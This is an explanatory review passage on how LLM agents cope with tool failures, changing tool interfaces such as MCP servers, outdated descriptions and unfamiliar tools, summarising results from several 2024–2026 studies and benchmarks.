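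Too many tool failures during training can prevent an agent from learning the task. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random during reinforcement learning of a model with 3 billion parameters. The model's later test results held up with failure rates of up to 5 per cent but clearly worsened at 10 per cent. According to the paper, the agent completed too few tasks to get a useful reward signal. In a task with 20 calls, 36 per cent of attempts are free of failures at a 5 per cent failure rate, but only 12 per cent are at a 10 per cent rate. Raising the rate gradually, as Gravina and colleagues did with their robot's weakened joints, might avoid this problem.

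### When a tool's interface changes

A tool can do the same job as before while the interface for finding and calling it changes. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) distinguishes three forms of this. The tool's description may still mention old field names, a parameter may be renamed, or the list may gain similar tools that distract from the right one.

Such changes are common among services that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to language models. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) monitored remote MCP services for 12 weeks and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent. They also compared successive published versions of 515 MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1 per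 cent.

The study measured the effect on agents by having a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers while preserving the tools' original capabilities. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, then again after three and five rounds of changes. Another model graded how well they completed the tasks, from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds |
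|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |

Adding tools lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, while removing them lowered scores by only 0.13. This is further evidence that an imperfect agent can do worse with extra actions, even if it could ignore them.

A new description can also mislead an agent when the tool itself still works. In one task, the agent had to list morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names, and the agent got a perfect score by searching with them. According to the revised description, users could look up station codes first. The agent did so, but then searched between only two stations and missed the other trains, and its score fell to 5.

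These results don't quite show a failure to adapt, because the agents read up-to-date descriptions at every stage and had no experience of the old versions to unlearn. Liu and colleagues had also selected the tasks because agents could solve them with the original tools, so almost any change was likely to make them harder. A test with older versions of real servers supports this interpretation. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones, so a score can fall even when the tools have not advanced.

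Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, tested outdated information more directly by giving models old tool descriptions while the server used new names, parameters and result formats. They compared ordinary training on examples of correct tool use with their own method, ToolEVO, in which the model explores many sequences of calls to changed tools and then trains on the sequences that solved the task. Both methods started from Llama3-8B, and the final tests used changes that appeared in neither method's training. The table shows the percentage of 700 easy tasks completed.

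| Model | Descriptions match the tools | Descriptions are outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama3-8B with ordinary training | 70.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama3-8B with ToolEVO | 66.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.0% |

Ordinary training nearly doubled the score on unchanged tools, but most of the gain disappeared when the tools changed. The model had apparently learned to rely on the tool descriptions. Without special training, GPT-4o lost only three points, so this weakness may matter less for stronger models.

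The test is also easier than some real changes. When an agent calls an old tool, the server returns an error that recommends the new one, so the agent can succeed by following the message. The service with the misnamed filter returns no such message.

ToolEVO also lets the model rewrite its tool descriptions. After the model succeeds with a new tool, it adds a summary of how to call the tool to its prompt. Without this step, the score with outdated descriptions falls from 61.6 to 55.4 per cent on easy tasks and from 28.3 to 21.9 per cent on hard ones. Reflecting on rejected calls matters more, since removing that step lowers the score on easy tasks to 41.7 per cent.

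Liu and colleagues likewise found that a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the most heavily changed servers from 6.24 to 6.71. The gain was about half of what the model had lost, but they didn't test whether memory would also have raised its score on the original servers. Stored notes also become outdated. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), agents need to record which version of a tool each note describes, but few systems do this. Without such records, an agent could follow its old notes instead of a correct new description.

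### Tools the model has never used

A model using an unfamiliar tool has to learn how to call it from the documentation instead of relying on memory. In the best cases, its accuracy barely drops. *AutoTool* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to choose from a collection of tools, then tested it with 1,346 tools, 886 of them new to it. Limiting the model to the new tools lowered its accuracy by less than 2 per cent on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

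That result shows that the model can substitute one tool for another, but not that it can take up a new kind of action, because a new calculator or search engine does much the same job as an old one. *SCRIBE* (2025) comes closer to the gripper problem. It gave a web search tool to an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to answer students' questions with other tools. The model used the new tool nine times across 27 questions designed to require a web search.

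This is far better than the delivery robot could do by random exploration. The description was enough to make the tool usable, but the model still ignored it in two thirds of the cases that called for it. The model also used web search 25 times across its original 192 questions, most of which didn't need it, and its scores fell slightly.

Training on other tools helps agents use unfamiliar ones, to a limited extent. In *ToolForge* (2025), a trained model with 8 billion parameters beat a 32-billion-parameter model without that training on three of four benchmarks with unfamiliar tools. In *GOAT* (2025), training also improved performance on new combinations of tools, though less than on familiar combinations.

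*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) trains models to try out a tool before relying on it. The benefit over training only on examples of correct use was largest on problems with unfamiliar tools. A trial can also reveal that the documentation is wrong. An agent that ran the sample count with and without the misnamed filter would get the same number both times and have good reason to distrust the filter.

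An agent can safely test a search tool repeatedly, but a trial payment spends real money and a trial deletion may be permanent. For tools like these, the agent needs a test version with no real effects, or it has to rely on the tool's description.
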